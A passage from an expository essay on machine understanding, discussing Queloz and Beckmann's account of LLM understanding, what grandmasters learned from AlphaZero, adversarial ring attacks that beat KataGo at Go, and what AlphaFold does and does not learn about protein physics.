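But worse mechanisms can also outweigh a reliable one. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that judges syllogisms by their logical form. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. In another study, models that had failed almost completely at balancing brackets reached close to 100% accuracy after researchers strengthened their more reliable mechanisms. A model can also perform well by using unreliable cues. A version of GPT-2 trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones relied partly on the actors' names.

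Queloz and Beckmann also report a new analysis, with André Freitas, of the network that gave taxi directions in Manhattan and seemed to have an impossible map. They recovered an accurate street map from it and traced its mistakes to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's position on the map, which became unreliable on detours and on trips longer than those in training. If this holds up, the earlier conclusion that the network lacked a coherent map was wrong, although having the map did not improve its directions. The analysis is forthcoming, so other researchers have yet to test it.

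Success at one task predicts success at a related one only if the same mechanisms produce both. Claude evidently uses different mechanisms to explain addition than to add. Queloz and Beckmann interpret potemkin understanding the same way. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and recognize that its own lines did not rhyme, so it had some of the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge did not control what it wrote.

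On this reading, a defender could claim that a model understands almost anything, because any failure might conceal a good mechanism that others overrode. Queloz and Beckmann guard against this by saying that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if its output comes from "sound circuitry", their term for internal machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the subject and uses it to get right answers. The case must activate this machinery correctly, and the machinery must control the output. By that standard, GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote the failed poem, even if it had a good mechanism for rhyme.

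The definition separates two qualities that test scores combine. The *depth* of a model's understanding depends on how accurate and general its machinery is, and its *hold* depends on how reliably that machinery determines the model's output. The taxi network's understanding of Manhattan was fairly deep, but its hold was weak. More training on the streets would not help much, but better tracking of the taxi's position might.

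Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that brains also contain several routes to the same result. They think people differ from LLMs mainly in how well they coordinate these routes. Someone who half remembers Kepler's laws can try to explain them to a child on a sheet of paper, notice what doesn't fit and correct it. LLMs can get a similar benefit from writing out their reasoning. In a 2026 experiment, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues steered a model without special training in reasoning towards planning, checking or backtracking at suitable moments. This closed most of the gap with a model that had been trained to reason. The first model could already do each of these things but was poor at choosing when.

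In *A model of understanding in deep learning systems* (2026), Freeborn calls the understanding found in deep networks "fractured", a less flattering word than "polyphonic". Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" suggests a unity that has been lost, and they regard a well-functioning plurality as a form of understanding in its own right. "Polyphonic" suits the paths that combined to give 95, because each supplied what the other lacked, but "fractured" seems the better word for a model that explains a rhyme scheme and then doesn't follow it. One rule that covers every case is also still more economical than a dozen that have to correct one another.

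### Whether anyone can do without the word

Queloz and Beckmann disagree with three groups, which they call anthropomorphisers, deflationists and indifferentists. Anthropomorphisers apply words like "understand" to LLMs without adjusting what the words mean. Deflationists, who they say include Bender, Chomsky and Shanahan, want to describe LLMs in statistical or mathematical terms. Indifferentists think it doesn't matter whether LLMs understand as long as their outputs are good.

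They offer what they call the reintroduction argument against the last two camps. Suppose a doctor with a puzzling patient consults an LLM, which suggests an unusual diagnosis. The doctor has to decide whether to trust it. Knowing that the model multiplied matrices or matched patterns doesn't help, because it would have done that whether the diagnosis was brilliant or absurd. A score of 95% on a medical test doesn't help enough either, since it may come from shortcuts. The doctor could ask how the model did on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which the doctor is still trying to find.

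So the doctor needs to know something about how the model reached its answer. This includes whether the diagnosis would change if the relevant facts changed, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant facts changed, and whether it fits the model's account of the disease's course and treatment. Philosophers have proposed each of these properties as a mark of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who draws the distinction the doctor needs has brought back the concept of understanding "in all but name".

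In the Anthropic study, researchers described a woman in the thirtieth week of pregnancy with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. It reached this answer using features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. At least in this case, Claude linked the symptoms through a disease, as a doctor would.

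The reintroduction argument works against anyone who says merely that LLMs match patterns, because only some patterns can be trusted. A careful deflationist can accept this and still avoid the word "understanding". Each of the doctor's questions is about a property with a plain name, such as sensitivity to causes, robustness or consistency, and researchers can measure all of them. Meteorologists, for example, decide how far to trust a weather model from its past errors and what they know of its equations, without asking whether it understands the weather.

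Queloz and Beckmann would reply that the meteorologists are also using the concept under other names. But that concept involves much less than the one most deflationists reject. Searle denied that symbols mean anything to a computer, and Fenoglio denies that a chatbot answers for what it says, but a doctor can check whether a diagnosis is robust without taking a position on either claim.

Their own definition gives the deflationist a further argument, because it rests entirely on "sound circuitry". A hospital could therefore tell its doctors that a diagnosis came from sound circuitry and never mention understanding. The word "understanding" also leads people to expect that whoever can explain a thing can do it, which Queloz and Beckmann themselves say is unsafe to assume with LLMs. McDermott, who wanted programmers to call their main loop G0034, would surely have preferred "sound circuitry".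 But "understanding" has the advantage that doctors, judges and teachers already use it to decide whom to rely on. Both sides could accept the same measurements and disagree only about which term is less likely to mislead.

Indifferentists can appeal to medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Trials can establish that a treatment is safe and effective without explaining why. A doctor can also check a model's suggestion of preeclampsia by measuring the protein in the patient's urine, which is much easier than inspecting the model. Each of Anthropic's diagrams covers a single question and leaves part of the computation unexplained, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that behavioural tests will often have to suffice.

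This answer is convincing when a result is easy to check or when trials have covered many cases like it. Anyone can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing how Claude adds. This answer is much less convincing when a patient has a rare disease that no laboratory test can confirm, because the doctor can't check the diagnosis and has no track record that clearly applies.

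## AlphaZero and what grandmasters learned from it

We can judge whether a chess program plays well from its results, without looking inside it. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but those programs relied on chess knowledge that people had written into them. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules, so it can't have copied from people the things it does better than they do.

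### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move, indicating how promising the move looks, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses both to look ahead.

As David Silver and colleagues describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the network begins with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays against itself, and training then changes the weights to reduce

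(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1), p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of its effort that the search spent on that move. The first term pulls the network's values towards actual results. The second pulls its first impression of a position towards what the search found after looking ahead. A better network makes the search better, and the better search then gives the network better targets. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in this way in nine hours, on thousands of specialized chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years.

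The search follows one line of moves at a time, adds a new position at the end, and has the network evaluate it. At each step it takes the move with the highest

Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the lines tried after move a, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position so far, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. The network gave a natural move a probability of 0.6, and after 80 tries its average value is 0.55. It gave a queen sacrifice only 0.05, but after 4 tries the sacrifice averages 0.60. The natural move scores 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or 0.62, and the sacrifice scores 0.60 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.70, so the search looks at the sacrifice next.

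"Pattern-based" fairly describes AlphaZero's network, but not its search. The search uses the exact rules of chess, which programmers supplied, to work out what would happen if a player made a certain move. Answering "what if" questions of this kind matters in ability-based accounts of understanding. The network and the search are hard to separate completely, though, because the network's patterns are largely a summary of earlier searches.

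### Results, and how much the network does alone

In the match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Critics had complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an unnatural time limit in an earlier match, and the later match addressed both complaints. AlphaZero also won 91% of its games against the shogi program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so its network must have been very good at identifying what the search could ignore. The same design learned all three games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

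These results are out of date. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3652 in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, had 3444. A player rated D points higher should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, so Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela. Stockfish has since added a small neural network for judging positions, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes, but it still depends on very fast search.

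Without search, AlphaZero's network is much weaker. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) gives it a rating of 1620 when it plays its most probable move, and 1853 when it plays the move that leads to the position it evaluates as best. Both ratings come from a tournament among programs, so they don't translate directly into human ratings, but they are far below superhuman level.

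Newer networks do better. The same paper's own network, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations, reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. The paper describes this as grandmaster level, though only against human opponents. A forum discussion, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, describes the result as impressive but below grandmaster level. Leela's network BT4 is probably stronger, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to none. That isn't much evidence of grandmaster strength, which starts at about 2500. A player rated 2300 who never drew would win five games in a row against that opponent about a quarter of the time.

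In some positions, recognizing a pattern works better than any amount of search. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down. Search is a poor way to recognize one because the stronger side makes no progress however far ahead one looks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, shows a network finding the only move that draws by reaching a fortress, and evaluating the position correctly.

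### Concepts without names

If AlphaZero plays better than people, its network may contain ideas about chess that people don't have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also found that simple readouts could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network of grandmaster strength. They could read off concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to its choice of move. The deeper layers may use non-human concepts, or they may combine human ones in a way that a simple readout can't separate.

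Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unfamiliar concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it had rejected. They then looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

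v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal numbers in the preferred and the rejected line. Imagine a network with three such numbers, which are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the lines 0.9 and 0.3, so whatever the first number stands for is a candidate for the reason behind the plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

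The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that the program learned so late is likely to be advanced. The method still produces many vectors that stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

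The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted from each set the main directions in which the network's internal numbers varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passes fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some grandmaster may still have had the idea. Schut and colleagues also admit that a complex concept may always be related to known ones.

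The surviving concepts have no names, so Schut and colleagues could only show them through examples, in positions where the same vector accounts for AlphaZero's plan. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The purpose of this detour becomes clear a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. The pawn's advance has weakened the black king just enough for this to work, and White would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

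### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some category. They assigned each one three or four concepts that none of the others had, with four puzzles per concept. In the first phase, the grandmasters looked for the best continuation in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

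| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper lists a gain of 6 for the fourth player, which would be correct if the last phase had also had 16 puzzles.) The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are tiny, and one of them gained only one correct answer. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these results, which add up to a gain of 11 puzzles. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence is much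 weaker than the reported figures suggest.

Schut and colleagues also describe no control group, which is the bigger problem. The players may have improved because the second phase taught them to expect strange, quiet moves from AlphaZero in general. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. They had already used a control with the networks, and could have designed one for the players just as easily by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. It would have been harder to carry out, because only a handful of people in the world are good enough to take part. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's, so the scores partly measure how well the players had learned to predict the program. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

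### Beyond human play but within human grasp

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp". If so, at least part of its superiority in chess comes from ideas that people can learn, not just from calculating faster than they can. That makes it a different kind of superiority from a pocket calculator's.

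The conclusion applies only to the concepts that passed the filters. Schut and colleagues kept those that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, which selected for concepts that a person might also learn. AlphaZero could have others that no person will ever learn, and this method would have discarded them.

The grandmasters, too, probably learned something more like a pattern than a principle. They saw solved examples without explanations, and the researchers found it hard to say in words what the examples had in common. Much of human chess skill works this way. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that a master who sees a position from a real game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back, but does hardly better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random. The master recognizes familiar configurations, many of which have no name. So in chess, at least,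 the contrast between human understanding and pattern-based competence is less sharp than for planetary orbits.

AlphaZero is plainly poor at explaining what it has learned. Six researchers needed a new mathematical method and two filters to turn that knowledge into a few dozen puzzles. Human players had already been learning from such programs more directly, by studying their games. An analysis of 2.8 million decisions by elite players, co-written by Nemanja Vaci, finds that the quality of top-level play rose substantially when neural-network programs arrived in the late 2010s, particularly among adults. The data can't show that the programs caused all of the improvement, but they are consistent with the idea that people can learn from a program without being given explanations.

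### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is in judging early which groups will survive.

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program, and it learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates its strength with different numbers of visits, which are the times the search passes through the position before each move. Without search, its rating is about 2740, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits it is about 3060, and with 512 it is about 4500, compared with 3845 for the top human.

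Wang and colleagues then trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The first version used a trick with the scoring rules to get KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple ban stopped it. The next version exploits a more serious weakness by letting KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

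| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it plays terrible Go and loses to amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones, a lead that a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5%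 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero as well. He seems to have understood the trick in a way that carried over to new opponents better than the adversary's version did.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo against new attacks. They also tried their own defence, training an adversary and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds.

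| Defence | KataGo's search per move | Won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, to May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice with rings, to May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a different adversary | 512 visits | 81% |

When Tseng and colleagues published in mid-2024, the defences had made attacks harder but had not stopped them. Nearly all the successful attacks used rings again, with a larger ring or a different arrangement of stones inside it. To people, these variants look like the same attack and seem equally easy to handle.

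Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a transformer, to test whether KataGo's older type of network was to blame. That program also lost to rings. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself, which all misjudge rings in the same way, is unlikely to correct the error.

How far this extends beyond Go is uncertain. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

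### Missing what a beginner sees

KataGo can lose a group that a beginner could save after a short explanation. Whether it can still understand Go better than any person depends partly on how much one forgives such lapses in people. Human understanding is uneven, and people judge it as a whole. In 2006, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz, but nobody concluded that he didn't understand checkmate. Paul Erdős, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, refused to believe the right answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with three doors, until a friend showed him a computer simulation. He still understood probability far better than the many amateurs who had the answer right.

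These comparisons are a weaker defence of KataGo than they seem. Kramnik's blunder was a lapse, and he would have seen the mate at once on any other day. KataGo makes the same mistake game after game, however much time it has. Erdős's error is more similar because he stuck to it, but it concerned one puzzle at the edge of his subject, whereas judging whether a group of stones will survive is close to the centre of Go.

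Tseng and colleagues give the opposite answer, that the programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". On this view, KataGo never had the concept of a safe group, only something that agrees with it in nearly every position in ordinary play. In this it resembles the models that could define a haiku but not write one. The failed repairs are the best evidence for this view. KataGo learned to defend one shape and then lost with the next, whereas someone who understood why one ring is in danger would see the danger in a larger ring. The network may detect the danger but have other mechanisms that outweigh it, as the polyphonic account would allow. Wang and colleagues found a few components in one layer that respond differently when a single stone breaks the ring, but this doesn't show that KataGo has the concept and fails to use it.

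It seems right to say that KataGo doesn't understand rings of stones but judges most other positions better than any professional does. Strength at Go is therefore not a single quantity that KataGo simply has more of. Elo ratings assume that it is, and they imply that an amateur should almost never beat a program rated 4500. The rating is still a good guide for a professional who uses KataGo to review an ordinary game, but it doesn't predict how KataGo will do against someone who is trying to build a ring.

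The two cases also differ in how much practice it took to learn from the other side. World champions seem to have learned something of AlphaZero's ideas from a dozen or so solved puzzles. KataGo had trained on rings for well over a year by May 2024, but a new adversary could still beat it with a bigger ring.

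## AlphaFold and prediction without a theory

Physicists know the forces that give a protein its shape, but for half a century that knowledge was little help in predicting that shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the first program to predict most protein shapes well, learned to do so mainly from proteins whose shapes were already known.

### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Most chains have a few hundred. In water, a chain usually folds into a particular shape within seconds or less, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it works on. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces the problem of predicting this shape to Christian Anfinsen's experiment of 1961. Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme with chemicals,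 and it regained its shape when he removed them. The order of the amino acids must therefore encode the shape, though there are exceptions.

The forces involved are familiar. Opposite charges attract, atoms can't overlap, and oily amino acids gather in the interior, away from the water. The folded shape is normally the one with the lowest free energy, which depends on disorder as well as energy. Finding it by trying every shape is hopeless. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At ten trillion a second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years.

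Forces pull a real protein chain towards the right shape, so it doesn't try every one. A program can simulate this by calculating the force on every atom, moving each atom slightly and repeating. But atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second therefore takes about 500 billion steps, each involving tens of thousands of atoms, most of them in the surrounding water. By 2011, Anton, a supercomputer built for these simulations, had folded a dozen small proteins.

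Speed is one difficulty, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) add in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that the physical models are not accurate enough and that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. Simulations use "force fields", formulas that approximate the true forces. The forces for and against folding nearly cancel, so small errors in these formulas can make a wrong shape look the most stable.

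### How AlphaFold 2 infers a shape

Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, which usually fold into nearly the same shape. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one in one version, and the charges are swapped in another. One mutation may have broken the attraction between them and a second restored it. If the two positions change together in hundreds of versions, they probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are 68 places apart in the chain. Biologists were using this clue before AlphaFold.

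AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for relatives of the given protein sequence and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. One database contains 2.2 billion sequences. The program also looks for known structures of similar proteins. The network then works with the alignment and a second table, which has an entry for every pair of positions in the sequence. It has 48 blocks, each of which uses each table to update the other.

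The entries for pairs have to be consistent with a single shape in space. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The developers therefore designed the updates to work on triangles of positions. A final stage starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves them into place. The network then processes the result again to refine it.

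DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures, and then on the network's own more confident predictions for other sequences. Its design includes some geometry and physics but no formula for hydrogen bonds, yet it places them correctly. At the end, a conventional force field adjusts the atoms to remove impossible bonds, but this does not make the structure more accurate by the usual measures.

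### CASP14 and the systems of 2026

Every two years, in a contest called CASP, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In the fourteenth contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next-best method's median error was 2.8 Å. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* lists the contest's summed scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group.

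Determining one protein structure by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that decades of such work had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 2's network predicts the structure of a protein of ordinary length in about a minute, and DeepMind soon ran it on nearly all human proteins.

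AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including ligands, the small molecules that make up many drugs. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that open programs such as Boltz-2 and Chai-1 now roughly match it on standard tests. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a successor to AlphaFold 3. On the hardest cases in a test with unfamiliar proteins and ligands, IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time, over 26 percentage points more than AlphaFold 3, according to company figures reported in Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026). The company has kept the system secret, so outsiders can't examine how it works.

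By August 2026, DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely done what it was built to do.

### When there may be no short explanation

AlphaFold is the best example for the argument that pattern-based understanding can be better than human understanding. A protein's shape depends on thousands of interactions, and often none of them dominates, so any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind will leave out too much to predict the shape. A network can combine a vast number of weak regularities, so it can model protein structure more accurately than a person who needs a simple explanation.

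Being able to weigh many cues could matter because cues that are weak individually can be accurate together. Suppose a yes-or-no question has many independent cues, each right 55% of the time. Someone who can weigh seven of them and goes with the majority will be right 61% of the time. With 101 cues the figure is 84%, and with 1,001 it is 99.9%. Real cues overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice.

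By Mitchell and Krakauer's criteria, protein structure should suit both statistical systems, because there is plenty of recorded knowledge about it, and people, because it has strong causal mechanisms. AlphaFold, the statistical system, still predicted structures better than people did. So people need to know the mechanism and also be able to calculate its consequences, as astronomers can with Newton's law for a single planet.

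The weak point of the argument is the claim that no short explanation exists. Failing to find one doesn't prove there isn't one, and some short explanations of protein structure have succeeded. In 1951, before anyone had determined the structure of a protein, Linus Pauling and his colleagues worked out from the geometry of chemical bonds that stretches of the chain should coil into a particular spiral, the alpha helix. It turned out to be one of the most common features of proteins. Another short explanation is that oily amino acids tend to gather inside the protein. Both ideas help explain why proteins have the shapes they do, though neither gives the shape of a particular protein.

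The network's advantage also depends on the cues being available. AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences. A regularity learned from natural proteins may also lead to wrong predictions when someone changes a protein in a way evolution never did.

### Pockets that should no longer hold a ligand

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this with altered proteins. In an earlier benchmark, AlphaFold 3 had placed over 93% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position when given the location of the pocket, compared with about 60% for a standard physics-based program. If AlphaFold 3 did this by tracking the forces between atoms, removing those forces should change its predictions.

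The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's binding pocket help hold ATP's negatively charged tail. Masters and colleagues tried three different ways of replacing all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP, and gave the new sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also used physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

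| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Chance of ATP staying bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All place ATP roughly correctly, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 | All keep it in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0.00 | Two keep it entirely in the pocket, and the others shift it only partly |
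| Amino acids of opposite size and polarity | 0.00 | ATP stays in the pocket, in much the same position |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation suggests that ATP would still bind much of the time. The other two tests are better evidence. In the phenylalanine test, 11 bulky rings should have filled the pocket, but some of the predictions had overlapping atoms.

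CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the tests on MEK1, which was not. Three of the four models placed its ligand nearly correctly before the changes and in almost the same position after them. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with ligands. Of its most confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand within 2 Å of its true position in the natural protein. After the researchers destroyed the pockets, between 42% and 52% still did.

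Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because changing 11 of about 300 amino acids hardly affects a database search. The network probably receives the same related sequences and known structures as before, and these still indicate an ATP pocket.

The question was also somewhat unfair, because the models have to put the ligand somewhere and they learned from structures in which it was nearly always bound. A chemist who had to mark a place for ATP on the altered protein might choose the old pocket too, but wouldn't draw overlapping atoms.

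The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative tail with more and more positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved it partly out of the pocket. In another test, they added methyl groups to glucose, making it bulkier and weakening its hold on a different enzyme. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of that enzyme's pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which seems too early, because glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time in Masters and colleagues' own simulation. They nevertheless describe Chai-1's result as the expected response.

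### Shapes that hardly change

Related tests have looked at the shape of the whole protein. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. Even with 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for proteins made of a single chain.

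They suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on memorized structures. Yet the predicted shapes were just as stable for proteins with no close relative in the training data, which memory of particular structures doesn't easily explain. The alignment may explain more, since ESMFold, which doesn't use one, changed its predictions much sooner.

Nobody measured the real shapes of these mutants, and natural proteins can share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ, so some of the unchanged predictions may be correct. But Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that laboratory experiments have shown to switch to another fold when particular amino acids change. AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original fold. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares predictions with measured changes and finds that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2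 have limited accuracy, especially for mutations with large effects.

Predicting a protein's final shape is also different from knowing how the protein reaches it. Some proteins fold in one step and others pass through an intermediate stage. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested whether the successive shapes that prediction programs produce on the way to an answer could distinguish the two kinds in 170 proteins. The programs did better than chance. The best of the seven they tested fully scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the length of the chain alone scored 0.739. AlphaFold 2, for which they had only one run per protein, seemed to perform similarly to the best program. Nobody had trained these programs to predict how proteins fold, so the result shows a limit on what they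 learned incidentally, not a fault in the structures they predict.

### Evidence that AlphaFold learned some physics

Roney and Ovchinnikov argue in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022) that AlphaFold 2 learned an approximate energy function, a rule that gives each possible shape a number, which is lowest for the folded protein. On their account, the network needs the related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape, which it then refines using the energy function. As evidence, they show that AlphaFold 2 can rank candidate structures by quality.

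*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* supports a limited version of this. LC8 is a protein that binds to many flexible partners, and AlphaFold's scores correlate with the measured binding strength. The researchers conclude that AlphaFold has learned an energy function that probably resembles the real one only near its lowest points. This would fit the results with altered pockets, since a network could judge small departures from natural structures well and still be badly wrong about a protein that no longer holds its ligand.

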